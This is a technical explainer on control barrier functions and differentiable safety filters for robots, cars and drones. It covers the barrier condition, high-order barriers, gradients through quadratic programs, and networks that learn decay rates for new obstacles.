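# Differentiable control barrier functions and safe control in new environments

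## Control barrier functions and the filter that enforces them

A control barrier function (CBF) is a tool from control engineering that turns a safety requirement, such as keeping clear of an obstacle, into a limit on the commands a machine's controller may issue at each moment. Engineers usually enforce the limit with a safety filter, a small optimisation program that sits between the controller and the motors. The controller may issue unsafe commands as it carries out its task. The filter passes a command through if it satisfies the limit and otherwise substitutes the closest command that does.

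*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) surveys applications to cars, quadrotors, walking robots and teams of robots. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports later tests on a modified F-16 fighter, covering fourteen scenarios over five flights. A CBF-based system kept the aircraft within limits on g-load, altitude and position throughout, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them.

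A few parameters, which engineers usually tune by hand, determine how early and how strongly a safety filter intervenes, and settings that work well in one environment can work badly in another. In *Learning Differentiable Safety-Critical Control using Control Barrier Functions*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2022) simulated a point moving in a plane towards a goal, with an obstacle in the way, and tuned the filter until the point took a short, smooth path round the obstacle. When they changed the obstacle but kept the settings, the point made a wide detour, although it could safely have passed much closer. They add that fixed settings can also fail to meet the safety requirement in a new environment.

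### The barrier condition

The theory covers machines whose motion obeys an equation of the form

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u.

Here x is the state (for a car, its position and speed), ẋ is the state's rate of change, and u is the control input. The term f(x) is the rate of change with no input, and g(x) describes how the input acts on the state. Such a system is control-affine, which means that in any given state, doubling the input doubles its effect.

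The designer defines the safe set as all states x with h(x) ≥ 0, where the barrier function h is smooth, positive inside the set and zero on its edge. For a round obstacle, h can be the squared distance to the obstacle's centre minus the square of its radius. The aim is forward invariance, meaning that a system that starts in the safe set never leaves it.

In the 1940s, Nagumo showed that whether a set is invariant depends only on what happens at its boundary. If the gradient of h is nonzero there, the set is invariant exactly when ḣ, the rate of change of h, is at least zero wherever h is zero. This condition alone is impractical for control because a controller enforcing it would do nothing until the machine reached the boundary. Some earlier versions of the theory instead required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere in the safe set. That keeps the machine safe but is much too strict, since a robot could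 then never move closer to an obstacle than it already was.

The modern condition lies between the two. It uses a class-K function α, meaning a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. The function h is a control barrier function if, in every state of the safe set, some allowed input u gives

ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)), where ḣ(x, u) = ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u).

h is allowed to fall quickly far from the edge, where it is large, but only slowly near the edge and not at all on it. Most designers choose a linear α, α(h) = ph, where the positive number p is the decay rate, in units of one over time.

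When α is linear, with α(h) = ph, the condition lets h fall no faster than ḣ = −ph. The solution of that equation is h(0)e^(−pt), which decays toward zero without reaching it. Any motion that satisfies the condition keeps h on or above this curve, so h cannot cross zero. For other class-K functions the curve has a different shape, but the argument is the same.

Ames and colleagues state the resulting theorem. If h is a CBF and its gradient does not vanish on the edge of the safe set, then any Lipschitz continuous controller that satisfies the condition makes the safe set forward invariant. Lipschitz continuity means that a small change in state never produces a disproportionate jump in the command. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then h is a CBF for some choice of α. So for such sets, the condition does not exclude any safety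 problem that has a solution.

If α is also defined for negative arguments, the condition applies outside the safe set too. There h is negative, so −α(h) is positive and h has to rise. A machine that noise or a modelling error has pushed out of the safe set therefore moves back towards it.

### The safety filter

Let u_nom be the command of the nominal controller, the one that pursues the task. The safety filter solves the following problem at each control step:

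minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² over all inputs u, subject to ∇h(x) · (f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x)).

The current state is known, so u is the only unknown in the constraint, and the constraint is linear in u because the system is control-affine. It divides the space of possible commands along a straight boundary, with the acceptable commands on one side. A second obstacle adds another linear constraint. Minimising a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, so the filter is usually called a CBF-QP. A computer can solve a program of this size many times a second.

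*On the Properties of Optimal-Decay Control Barrier Functions* (Ong, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the solution when there is one constraint and no limit on the input. Let m = ∇h · (f + g u_nom) + α(h), the margin by which the nominal command satisfies the condition. If m is zero or more, the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, it adds a correction along the input direction that raises h fastest, just large enough to bring the margin up to zero.

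*Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (Moon, Orosz and Fathy, 2026) works through a one-dimensional case in which this can be done by hand. An object moves along a line at position x, and the input is its velocity. A wall stands at 1 m, and the designer wants the object to stay at 3 m or beyond. The nominal controller heads for a target at 0 m, behind the wall, with velocity −0.5x. With h = x − 3 and a decay rate of 3 per second, the filter outputs the larger of −0.5x and −3(x − 3), which are equal at x = 3.6 m. Beyond 3.6 m, the object follows the nominal controller. Between 3.6 m and 3 m, it slows down in proportion to its remaining distance from 3 m. When Moon and colleagues started the object at 2 m, already too close to the wall, the filter pushed it back out towards 3 m.

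Some CBF systems don't use a quadratic program. The barrier on the F-16 comes from predicting where a backup manoeuvre would take the aircraft, and finding the gradient of such a barrier takes a lot of computation when the model has many state variables. Singletary and colleagues therefore mix the pilot's command with the backup command, using a weight between 0 and 1 that favours the backup more as the aircraft nears a limit. But most learning methods in this field build on the quadratic program.

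The theorem does not specify the class-K function α, which makes learning possible. Ong and colleagues point out that if the input is unlimited and affects ḣ in every state, any class-K function is compatible with the system, so the choice affects how the machine moves but not whether it stays safe. If the actuators have limits, or the input does not affect ḣ in some states, a badly chosen α can leave the filter with no acceptable command.

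### Relative degree

The controller in the example above sets the object's velocity directly, which is unrealistic. Real motors and brakes produce forces, and forces change acceleration. For a car approaching a wall, let d be the distance to the wall, v the closing speed and u the acceleration towards the wall, and let h = d. Then ḣ = −v, which does not depend on u. The CBF condition becomes −v ≥ −pd. Whether it holds depends only on the current state, so the filter cannot enforce it at that instant by changing u.

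Differentiating once more gives ḧ = −u, which contains the input u. The relative degree of h is the number of times h must be differentiated with respect to time until the input appears, so here it is 2. Requirements on position usually have relative degree 2 in machines driven by forces. More formally, h has relative degree r if the coefficient of u is zero in its first r − 1 derivatives and non-zero in the r-th. According to *High-Order Matrix Control Barrier Functions* (2026), if that last coefficient is non-zero throughout the relevant set and the input is unlimited, h is a high-order barrier function of the kind described below.

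The remedy is to build a chain of functions that ends in one the input can influence. The exponential CBF, which Ames and colleagues present in detail, does this with linear steps:

- ν₀ = h
- ν₁ = ν̇₀ + p₁ν₀
- ν₂ = ν̇₁ + p₂ν₁

and so on up to ν_r, which contains u. The filter's constraint is ν_r ≥ 0. For relative degree 2 it reads, written out,

ḧ + (p₁ + p₂)ḣ + p₁p₂h ≥ 0.

The designer chooses the decay rates p₁ and p₂, which must be real and positive. Papers often collect the resulting coefficients, p₁p₂ and p₁ + p₂, in a vector K-alpha. When the two sides of the formula are equal, it describes a spring with a strong damper, whose displacement h falls to zero without overshooting. Complex rates would correspond to a weak damper. The lower bound on h would then oscillate and drop below zero, so the car could hit the wall.

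Holding the last function at zero or above protects the first because each link repeats the argument for the simple barrier condition. If ν₂ ≥ 0, then ν̇₁ ≥ −p₂ν₁, so ν₁ stays at or above zero if it starts there. Then ν̇₀ ≥ −p₁ν₀, so ν₀, which is h, also stays at or above zero if it starts there.

The high-order CBF generalises the exponential CBF. *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (Xiao and Belta, 2019) replaces each linear step with an arbitrary class-K function αᵢ, so that ψ₀ = h and ψᵢ = ψ̇ᵢ₋₁ + αᵢ(ψᵢ₋₁). If every αᵢ is linear, the result is exactly the exponential CBF. *High-Order Control Barrier Functions* (Xiao and Belta, 2022) gives a fuller treatment that also covers time-varying barriers.

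Both versions require h and every other function in the chain before the last to be at least zero at the starting state. The filter then keeps invariant the set of states where all of these functions are at least zero. For an exponential CBF, each rate pᵢ must therefore be at least −ν̇ᵢ₋₁/νᵢ₋₁, evaluated at the starting state. If h is positive at the start, a large enough rate satisfies this bound. Xiao and Belta note, however, that no class-K function helps if the machine is exactly on the edge and moving outwards.

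Moon and colleagues show what happens when a designer ignores this. They gave their object an acceleration input of unlimited size, set the rates to 4.5 and 0.5 per second, and launched it towards the wall at 25 m/s. It stayed safe when it started 10 m away but hit the wall when it started 5 m away, although 5 m is 2 m on the safe side of the 3 m line. At the 5 m start, ν₁ = −25 + 4.5 × 2 = −16, which is negative, so the theorem did not apply. The object hit the wall because the filter never commanded enough braking, even though the input had no limit.

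A subtler failure occurs where the coefficient of u vanishes inside the safe set. Consider a robot that must stay inside a disc of radius R, with acceleration as its input and h equal to R² minus the squared distance from the centre. At the centre, ḣ is zero and ḧ is minus twice the squared speed, whatever the input. For linear steps, the constraint then holds only if the speed is at most R√(p₁p₂/2). A faster robot violates the constraint even though it is as far from the edge as possible and passes the test on the starting state. Ong and colleagues warn that exponential and high-order CBFs may fail to exist even for such harmless-looking problems. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) relaxes the definition so that the input's coefficient in the r-th derivative may vanish in places, provided the barrier inequality still has a solution there. The input must still be absent from the lower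 derivatives. Avoiding a round obstacle does not cause this problem, because the coefficient vanishes only at the obstacle's centre, which is outside the safe set.

### Braking before a wall

The car and the wall are enough to show what the decay rate does. Set both rates equal to p, as Xiao and Belta do in one version of their car-following example. With h = d, ḣ = −v and ḧ = −u, the constraint ḧ + 2pḣ + p²h ≥ 0 becomes

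u ≤ p²d − 2pv.

Suppose the nominal controller holds speed constant, with the command u = 0. The filter does nothing as long as the right-hand side is positive. It starts braking when p²d = 2pv, at the distance d = 2v/p. For a car at 5 m/s, this is 10 m if p = 1 per second and 3.3 m if p = 3 per second.

From that point on, the car satisfies the constraint with equality, which determines its motion. Braking rises from zero, peaks 1/p seconds later at pv/e (where v is the original speed and e is about 2.72), and then fades as the car slowly approaches the wall.

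| Car at 5 m/s | p = 1 per second | p = 3 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which braking begins | 10 m | 3.3 m |
| Hardest braking | 1.8 m/s² | 5.5 m/s² |
| Time to go from 10 m to 1 m from the wall | 3.3 s | 2.0 s |
| Shortest distance at which the car may start | 5 m | 1.7 m |

A low rate makes the car brake early and approach slowly, while a high rate lets it brake later and more abruptly. At either rate, the car won't reach the wall if it starts far enough away and its brakes can deliver the braking the filter commands.

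The last row of the table comes from the starting condition. Here ν₁ = −v + pd, so the car must start at a distance of at least v/p, which is at least 1/p seconds from impact at its current speed. With unlimited braking, a car could stop from any distance greater than zero, so the filter with p = 1 excludes many states that are not dangerous. *BarrierNet* (Xiao, Hasani and colleagues, 2021) notes that high-order barrier conditions in general are sufficient but not necessary for safety, and may keep a machine much further from obstacles than it needs to be.

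A setting that works in one place can fail in another. If the car in the same row keeps p = 1 and 5 m/s but starts only 4 m from the wall, then ν₁ = 4 − 5 = −1. The filter brakes at once and satisfies its constraint the whole time, yet the distance follows (4 − t)e^(−t), which reaches zero after four seconds, and the car touches the wall at about 2 cm/s. Any rate above 1.25 would have prevented this. At higher speeds, the same failure becomes the crash that Moon and colleagues simulated. A new obstacle changes h and with it the smallest rate that satisfies the theorem, which is one way the hand-tuned settings of Ma and colleagues can fail.

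The shape of the class-K function matters as well as the rate. In their 2019 paper, Xiao and Belta simulated a car that starts at 20 m/s, 100 m behind a vehicle travelling at 13.9 m/s, and must stay at least 10 m behind it. With linear functions and p = 1, the gap after 15 seconds was within 4 cm of this minimum. With quadratic functions and p = 0.02, it was still 15.7 m above the minimum. A quadratic function is more permissive when h is large and stricter when h is small, so the car stayed farther back.

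The best value of p therefore depends on the environment, and no single value will suit them all. If the car's destination is a doorway 2 m before the wall, p = 1 wastes time on every trip. If the floor is wet and the tyres can manage only 3 m/s², p = 3 requires more braking than they can provide. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (Kim, Kee and Panagou, 2025) describes the same trade-off for robots with limited actuators, where conservative parameters make the constraint take effect early and produce slow or roundabout motion, while aggressive ones can leave the filter with no solution near an obstacle.

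### What a network could learn

A designer who wants one controller for many environments can train the nominal controller, the barrier function or the decay rates. These are easy to confuse because all three may be outputs of a neural network used with the same quadratic program, but what remains of the safety guarantee depends on which of them is trained.

Of the components that can be learned, the nominal controller poses the least risk to safety, because the filter corrects its unsafe commands just as it corrects a human pilot's. The theorem doesn't assume that the nominal commands are good. A badly trained controller leads to poor progress, such as a robot that stands safely in front of an obstacle and never gets around it. In *BarrierNet*, a network can supply the reference command inside the quadratic program, and the same training can also set the decay rates.

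Learning the barrier is attractive when nobody can write down a suitable h, but a network that merely resembles a barrier function does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. Someone still has to check that the region where the network is positive contains no dangerous states and that, at every state in that region, some allowed input satisfies the barrier condition.

Ma and colleagues keep the formula for h and train a network to set only the decay rates, based on the starting state and a description of the obstacle. The theorem holds however badly the network has learned, provided that the rates are positive and large enough for that starting state, the system model is correct, and the actuators are strong enough. Under these conditions, a poorly trained network wastes time and energy, but the car still stops before the wall.

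There can also be more parameters to tune than in the car example. *TTCBF* (2026) notes that a high-order CBF needs one class-K function for each link of the chain, so the number of parameters grows with the relative degree. It proposes a different barrier condition that needs only one class-K function for any relative degree. Ma and colleagues keep the chain and learn all its rates together to improve the machine's path. The rates affect the path only through the filter's commands, so the training signal has to pass back through the quadratic program.

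## Training through the safety filter

Training changes a network's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss, which measures how badly the machine performed. Each step requires the gradient of the loss. If a safety filter sits between the network and the motors, part of that gradient is the derivative of the filter's output. The word "differentiable" in "differentiable control barrier function" refers to this derivative, which describes how the solution of the quadratic program changes when a decay rate or a nominal command changes slightly. It does not refer to the barrier function h, which must have derivatives in every CBF method, even when nothing is learned, because the barrier condition contains ∇h. An optimisation problem inside a network that lets gradients through in this way is called a differentiable layer.

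### The derivative with one constraint

With one constraint and no limit on the input, the derivative follows from the formula that Ong and colleagues give for the filter's solution. Take a linear class-K function, so that the margin of the nominal command is m = ∇h · (f + g u_nom) + ph, and write a = gᵀ∇h for the direction of the correction. Adding ca to the command raises the margin by c‖a‖², and when m is negative the filter has to raise it by −m, so c = −m/‖a‖². Written out, the solution is

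- u* = u_nom, if m ≥ 0
- u* = u_nom − (m/‖a‖²)a, if m < 0.

The decay rate appears only in m, and the derivative of m with respect to p is h. This gives

- du*/dp = 0, if m > 0
- du*/dp = −(h/‖a‖²)a, if m < 0.

A higher rate weakens the correction by an amount proportional to h. At the edge of the safe set, h is zero, so the rate has no effect there.

The braking car has relative degree 2, and p enters its constraint differently, but the calculation is just as short. With a nominal command of zero, the filter's output is

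u* = min(0, p²d − 2pv),

where a negative value means braking. Suppose the car is 4 m from the wall, closing at 5 m/s, with p = 2 per second. Then p²d − 2pv = 16 − 20 = −4, so the filter brakes at 4 m/s². The derivative is du*/dp = 2pd − 2v = 6. Raising p to 2.1 should therefore change the command by about 0.6, and it does: the braking falls to 3.4 m/s².

At p = 3 the same expression is 36 − 30 = +6, so the constraint allows the nominal command, the filter leaves it unchanged, and the derivative is zero. The switch happens at p = 2.5, where the derivative drops abruptly from 10 to 0.

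The slope also changes sign at p = v/d = 1.25, where braking peaks at 6.25 m/s². Below that value, raising the rate makes the car brake harder. These are exactly the rates that fail the theorem's starting condition for this state, so if training moves the rate below 1.25, the gradient has the opposite sign to the gradient at a valid rate.

### Several constraints

With several constraints, the solution depends on which of them are active, and there is no equally simple formula. The filter's problem is to minimise ½‖u − u_nom‖² subject to Au ≤ b, where each barrier condition supplies one row of A and one entry of b. The decay rates appear only in b. Along with u*, a solver can return a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 for each constraint, which measures how hard that constraint pushes the command away from u_nom. The solution satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard test of optimality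 for such problems:

- u* − u_nom + Aᵀλ = 0
- λᵢ(Aᵢu* − bᵢ) = 0 for every constraint i,

together with Au* ≤ b. The second condition means that a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero.

If b changes by a small amount db, then u* and λ must change so that these equations still hold. Differentiating them gives

- du + Aᵀdλ = 0
- λᵢ(Aᵢdu − dbᵢ) + (Aᵢu* − bᵢ)dλᵢ = 0.

These equations are linear in the unknowns du and dλ, so a computer can find the derivative without a formula for the solution. When the car is at p = 2, we have A = 1, b = −4, u* = −4 and λ = 4. The second equation becomes 4(du − db) = 0, so du = db. Since b = p²d − 2pv, we get db = 6dp, as before. At p = 3, we have λ = 0 and u* − b = −6, so the second equation gives dλ = 0 and the first gives du = 0.

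*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) showed how to differentiate through the solution of a general quadratic program and made this practical inside neural networks. The backward pass solves one linear system to get the gradient of the loss with respect to every entry of the program's matrices and vectors. The solver has already factorised essentially the same matrix to find the solution, so the backward pass adds little computation. Amos and Kolter also proved that, if the objective is strictly convex and no equality constraint is redundant, the solution is differentiable everywhere except on a set of measure zero. A CBF filter meets both conditions whenever it has a solution. However, solve time grows with the cube of the number of variables or constraints, and Amos and Kolter put the practical limit at somewhat under 1,000 dimensions, and much lower for real-time use.

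*Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* (Agrawal, Amos and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to a much larger class of convex problems. The user writes the problem in CVXPY, a modelling language, and the software converts it to a standard form, solves it and differentiates the result. High-order barriers can contain terms such as p₁p₂, but the grammar forbids multiplying two parameters directly, so the surrounding program must compute the product and pass it to the layer as a single number. The chain rule then gives the gradient with respect to the rates p₁ and p₂, as it does in the BarrierNet of Xiao and colleagues.

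*Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (Zhang and Tron, 2026) uses this method to fit the rates to a person's preferences. A pilot steers a drone with a stylus and feels a force proportional to the difference between the filter's command and the pilot's own. The drone always follows the pilot's command, and the filter only produces the force. After a simulated flight, the pilot replayed the recording and made the force stronger or weaker at a few moments. Zhang and Tron then adjusted the filter's two coefficients, which for the car would be p² and 2p, to bring its forces closer to the edited ones. The mean squared error fell by 19.4% with one pair of coefficients for all obstacles, and by 23.1% with separate pairs for the two most relevant kinds of object. Both figures come from the same 358 samples used for fitting, all from one recorded flight,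 so they do not show how well the coefficients would suit another flight.

Zhang and Tron require only that both coefficients be positive. If the filter controlled the drone, the underlying rates p₁ and p₂ would also have to be real, which means the coefficient of ḣ would have to be at least twice the square root of the coefficient of h. Learning p₁ and p₂ directly and keeping them positive meets both requirements.

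### Gradients over a whole trajectory

Zhang and Tron could treat each sample separately because the person had indicated the right force for it. Usually nobody knows the right command at each instant, only what a good trip looks like, so the loss covers a whole simulated trajectory, or rollout. A simulator advances the state in steps of length Δt,

x_{t+1} = x_t + Δt(f(x_t) + g(x_t)u*_t),

and the loss adds up a cost at every step, plus a final cost for missing the target. Vega, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-end QP-based policies*, set out the resulting chain: the parameters determine the solution of the quadratic program, the solution determines the command, the command determines the next state, and the states and commands determine the loss. Training follows the chain backwards.

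A decay rate that stays constant during the trip affects each command in two ways. It changes the constraint at that moment, and it has already changed the earlier commands, which brought the machine to a different state:

du*_t/dp = ∂u*_t/∂p + (∂u*_t/∂x)(dx_t/dp).

The table shows the car over four steps of 0.1 s from the same starting point, with p = 2.

| Time | Distance | Closing speed | Command | Direct effect of p | Total effect of p |
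|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 4.00 m | 5.00 m/s | −4.00 m/s² | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 0.1 s | 3.50 m | 4.60 m/s | −4.40 m/s² | 4.80 | 2.40 |
| 0.2 s | 3.04 m | 4.16 m/s | −4.48 m/s² | 3.84 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 s | 2.62 m | 3.71 m/s | −4.35 m/s² | 3.07 | −0.96 |

The direct effect stays positive, but the total effect is negative by the fourth step. With a higher rate, the car brakes less at first, so by the fourth step it is closer and moving faster, and has to brake harder. A gradient that ignored the earlier steps would still be positive, as if a higher rate always meant gentler braking.

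If a network chooses the rate p, as in the method of Ma and colleagues, the gradient of the trajectory loss J with respect to a network weight w is (dJ/dp)(dp/dw). If the network is the nominal controller, it contributes a term to the gradient at every time step. In either case, training requires a differentiable model of the machine.

### Zero gradients, kinks and repeated solves

The zero derivative at p = 3 is a problem for training because a gradient method doesn't update a parameter whose gradient is zero. For this reason, Zhang and Tron dropped the samples in which the filter was idle. The problem often goes away during a rollout. The car continues at 5 m/s, the filter starts to brake at 3.3 m, and the loss depends on p from then on. But if the trip ends before that point, the filter never intervenes and the rate stays unchanged. That does no harm on this trip, but the rate has not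 been trained for one that goes closer to the wall.

The nominal controller, by contrast, loses some or all of its gradient when the filter is active. The filter cancels any change to the nominal command across the constraint's boundary and passes only changes along it. The car has a single input, so it has no direction along the boundary, and only one of the decay rate and the nominal command receives a direct gradient at any instant. A robot moving in a plane keeps some gradient for both, because its nominal controller can still learn to steer sideways around an obstacle.

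Kinks need not prevent training, since most neural networks already contain them in their ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and the input itself otherwise. Amos and Kolter point out, as do Vega and colleagues, that a ReLU is the solution of a small quadratic program that finds the non-negative number nearest to the input. Training rarely lands exactly on a kink. If it does, the differentiated KKT equations may have no unique solution, and the software of Agrawal and colleagues substitutes a least-squares answer, which they call a heuristic. However, the gradient jumps at a kink. For the car at 4 m, the slope is 9.2 at p = 2.4 and zero at p = 2.6, so a seemingly useful step can move the rate to a value where the gradient vanishes.

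The number of solves is a more practical difficulty, because each rollout requires one per time step and each batch contains many rollouts. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 trajectories per update with a time step of 0.02 s. At those settings, ten-second rollouts would require 256,000 solves per update.

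Chen and colleagues avoid the solver by merging all the barrier functions into one,

h̃ = −(1/β) log Σⱼ exp(−βhⱼ),

which leaves a single constraint and hence the closed-form solution above. The merged function never exceeds the smallest hⱼ, so its safe set lies inside the true one. The price is some caution: with M obstacles, h̃ can be lower than the smallest hⱼ by up to (log M)/β. For five obstacles and β = 5, that is 0.32.

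### Adding the filter afterwards

Training through the filter takes a lot of computation, so an obvious alternative is to train the nominal controller without it and add the filter at deployment. The safety theorem applies equally to both approaches, but their performance differs because the filter corrects each command without accounting for what happens next. A controller trained without the filter can keep issuing commands that the filter has to override, resulting in poor performance over the whole trip.

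Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) compared the two approaches in *Differentiable Safe Controller Design through Control Barrier Functions*. They fixed the barrier function in advance and trained only the nominal controller. In the first task, a car had a target speed of 30 m/s but had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind another car travelling at 16 m/s. In the second, two aircraft had to pass each other without coming too close. They also tested model predictive control, which plans a sequence of future commands at every step and is slow to run.

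| Controller | Cruise control: cost | Cruise control: training time per epoch | Aircraft: cost | Aircraft: training time per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network with no filter (unsafe) | 640.3 | 0.03 s | 712.0 | 0.24 s |
| Same network, filter added afterwards | 818.2 | 0.03 s | 2557.6 | 0.24 s |
| Network trained through the filter | 258.3 | 11.0 s | 1900.7 | 133.0 s |
| Network with a gauge map | 270.9 | 8.3 s | 2157.8 | 101.5 s |
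| Model predictive control | 269.3 | none | 1346.8 | none |

Training through the filter cut the cost by 68% in the first task and 26% in the second, but it made each epoch, or pass of training, several hundred times slower. The slowdown only affects training. In use, the two filtered networks took almost the same time to compute their commands.

The size of the gain is uncertain, since each cost is an average over only five starting states. The baseline was also weak in the cruise-control task. Even without a filter, when it was free to break the distance rule, the ordinary network had more than twice the cost of the one trained through the filter, so the filter can't account for the whole gap. The aircraft result is easier to interpret because the unfiltered network did well, and its cost more than tripled when Yang and colleagues added the filter.

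The gauge map in the table is their alternative to the quadratic program. It rescales a network output from a fixed box to fit the set of acceptable commands, using a safe command in that set's interior as the center. Different outputs always give different commands, whereas the filter sends many nominal commands to the same point on the boundary, which is why it blocks part of the gradient. Even so, the gauge map did slightly worse in both tasks, though it was faster to train and run.

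### Training larger systems

Until recently, the computation required for differentiation limited training through CBF filters to small systems, typically with at most 16 state variables. In *End-to-End Learning of Safe Optimal Feedback Control in High Dimensions*, Li, Kan and colleagues (2026) trained controllers for groups of up to 100 simulated quadcopters, with 1,200 state variables and 400 inputs in total. The network is the nominal controller, as in the work of Yang and colleagues.

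Li and colleagues changed both the solver and the gradient. Their solver repeats a cheap update, y ← T(y), until y stops changing. The exact derivative of the final y with respect to the network's weights θ is

dy/dθ = (I − ∂T/∂y)⁻¹ ∂T/∂θ,

which requires solving a large linear system at every time step of every trajectory. Jacobian-free backpropagation replaces the inverse with the identity matrix and keeps only ∂T/∂θ. In code, the solver runs to convergence without recording anything, then performs one more update, and the program differentiates only that last update. The result is deliberately wrong. If y were a single number and ∂T/∂y were 0.5, the approximation would have the right sign but half the right size. In many dimensions the direction can be off as well.

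Li and colleagues proved that, under stated conditions, following the approximate gradient still reduces the training loss, and training comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point, under a definition of "stationary" that allows for kinks. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for training a controller through a filter of this kind. However, a stationary point need not be a good controller, and the proof covers only an idealised continuous version of training that averages over all starting states. It also assumes that the rows of A are linearly independent in every state. If each obstacle has its own constraint, this is impossible when there are more obstacles than inputs, as in one of Li and colleagues' own test cases, a planar robot with two inputs and three obstacles.

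The new method was the only one to train successfully on all six experimental tasks. For 30 quadcopters, it used at most 235 MB of graphics memory, compared with peaks of 2,240 MB for the standard software by Agrawal and colleagues and 4,028 MB for differentiating through every solver update. For 100 quadcopters, both alternatives exceeded the 16 GB limit. The standard software also became numerically unstable on the quadcopter tasks, which Li and colleagues attribute to nearly singular KKT systems that amplify small errors.

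Exact gradients still have an advantage where computing them is practical. With 50 simple velocity-controlled robots, the standard software reached a cost of 75.9 along the trajectory and 0.13 at the end, compared with 82.3 and 0.75 for the approximate method. In the other tasks the standard software could handle, it ended closer to the target, but the approximate method had lower costs along the trajectory.

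Vega and colleagues go further and train every part of a quadratic program: its objective, its constraints and the way it turns a solution into a command. Their programs plan ahead or represent a neural network and contain no barrier condition, so the results are not direct evidence about safety filters, but they do show that gradients through rollouts can produce controllers that cope with variation. In one test, a simulated lunar lander carried sloshing fuel that its controller did not model. They trained one controller with a single slosh model and another with randomly varied ones, then ran both on the same 1,000 vehicles, which differed in their slosh and starting conditions. The second controller's worst landing error was less than a third of the first's.

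In another experiment, a small Crazyflie drone flew in a 5 m/s wind from an industrial fan. Over five trials, the trained controller reached its target faster than two hand-tuned ones and removed the steady position error they left. Training also tuned the controller's wind estimator, which stayed at a fixed setting in the hand-tuned versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training the quadratic program.

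### Places where the machine gets stuck

A safety filter can also stop a machine that would otherwise reach its goal. Suppose a robot moves in a two-dimensional plane, with velocity as its input, and heads straight for a goal on the other side of a round obstacle. At the obstacle's edge, the nominal command points directly into the obstacle, so the filter cancels the whole command and the robot stops. Control engineers call this point an unwanted equilibrium. If it is unstable, a robot slightly to one side slides around the obstacle and almost no trajectory ends there, whereas a robot that comes near a stable one always drifts back and gets stuck.

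A network that sets only the decay rates can change how the robot approaches these resting points, but it can't remove them. At rest, ḣ is zero, and where the filter overrides the nominal command, the barrier condition holds with equality. This gives 0 = −ph, where p is the decay rate, so h must be zero for any positive p. The resting points therefore lie on the edge of the safe set, where the term ph vanishes, so p does not affect where they are. The same argument works for the high-order condition, where ḣ and ḧ are both zero at rest.

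Chen and colleagues therefore tuned the nominal controller as well. They jointly trained the gain of a linear nominal controller, the decay rate, and a weighting matrix that determines which changes to the command the filter treats as small. The loss was the squared distance from the goal at the end of the trajectory, plus a tenth of the same quantity accumulated along the way. A robot that gets stuck has a high loss, so training moves the parameters towards values that free it. Every update also keeps the nominal controller stabilising, so without the filter it would always bring the robot to the goal.

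They tested this on a simulated robot moving in a two-dimensional plane, with velocity as its input. Inside a disc-shaped safe set, the initial controller had two unwanted equilibria, one of them stable, and they observed none after training. With one round obstacle, training replaced a stable equilibrium with what appeared to be an unstable one. No better outcome was possible, because earlier theory shows that a linear nominal controller with a filter always has at least one unwanted equilibrium in this case. With five elliptical obstacles inside a box, there were three stable unwanted equilibria before training and only unstable ones afterwards, and every trajectory they sampled after training reached the goal. Their proof covers the stability of the nominal controller and the convergence of training, but it doesn't guarantee that training removes the stable unwanted equilibria. They infer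 this from the sampled trajectories, none of which got stuck.

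## Decay rates chosen once for each environment

Gradients through the filter can be used to tune its decay rates for one obstacle, but a new obstacle would require tuning them again. To avoid this, Ma and colleagues train a network, the alpha-net, in advance to choose the rates. Before each run, it takes a description of the obstacle and the robot's starting state as input and outputs a set of decay rates, which the filter uses unchanged until the run ends. They aim to keep the robot safe in new environments and have it perform well there. They support the safety claim with a theorem and the performance claim with simulations, so the two claims need separate examination.

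### The training problem

In the experiments, an environment is a plane with an elliptical obstacle. The environment vector e has five entries: two for the position of the obstacle's centre, two for its size and one for its angle. The barrier function is

h = (y − y_c)ᵀQ(y − y_c) − 1,

where y is the robot's position, y_c is the obstacle's centre, and the matrix Q encodes the size and angle. It equals −1 at the centre, zero on the edge of the ellipse, and more than zero outside. For a round obstacle of radius R, it is the squared distance from the centre divided by R², minus 1.

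The controller's filter uses the vector e to construct h, and its network uses e to set how fast h may fall. If the filter has the wrong e, it puts the barrier in the wrong place and the robot may hit the real obstacle. If e is correct but the network responds badly to it, the rates are unsuitable but the barrier is still in the right place.

Training looks for network weights θ that solve

minimise E[L(τ, e, x₀)] over θ, with e drawn from P_e and x₀ from P₀.

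Here P_e is a distribution of environments, P₀ is a distribution of starting states, and L is the loss for the trajectory τ that the filtered robot follows. This differs from ordinary tuning because it averages the loss over environments.

The performance part of the loss is the sum of ‖x_t − x_goal‖² over all time steps, so a robot keeps it low by reaching the goal quickly and staying there. It does not reward smooth motion, low effort or staying far from the obstacle. During training the filter has a slack variable, which Ma and colleagues penalise in the loss and remove for testing.

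Each training iteration draws 30 obstacles from a Gaussian distribution and a random starting state for each, simulates eight seconds of motion per obstacle, and takes one gradient step on the average loss. After 100 iterations, the network has trained on 3,000 runs. The nominal controller stays fixed during training. It is a linear quadratic regulator, a standard feedback law that steers towards the goal and ignores obstacles. Ma and colleagues proposed training the nominal controller and the filter together as one extension, and Chen and colleagues later did this for linear systems, but without a network that takes the environment as input.

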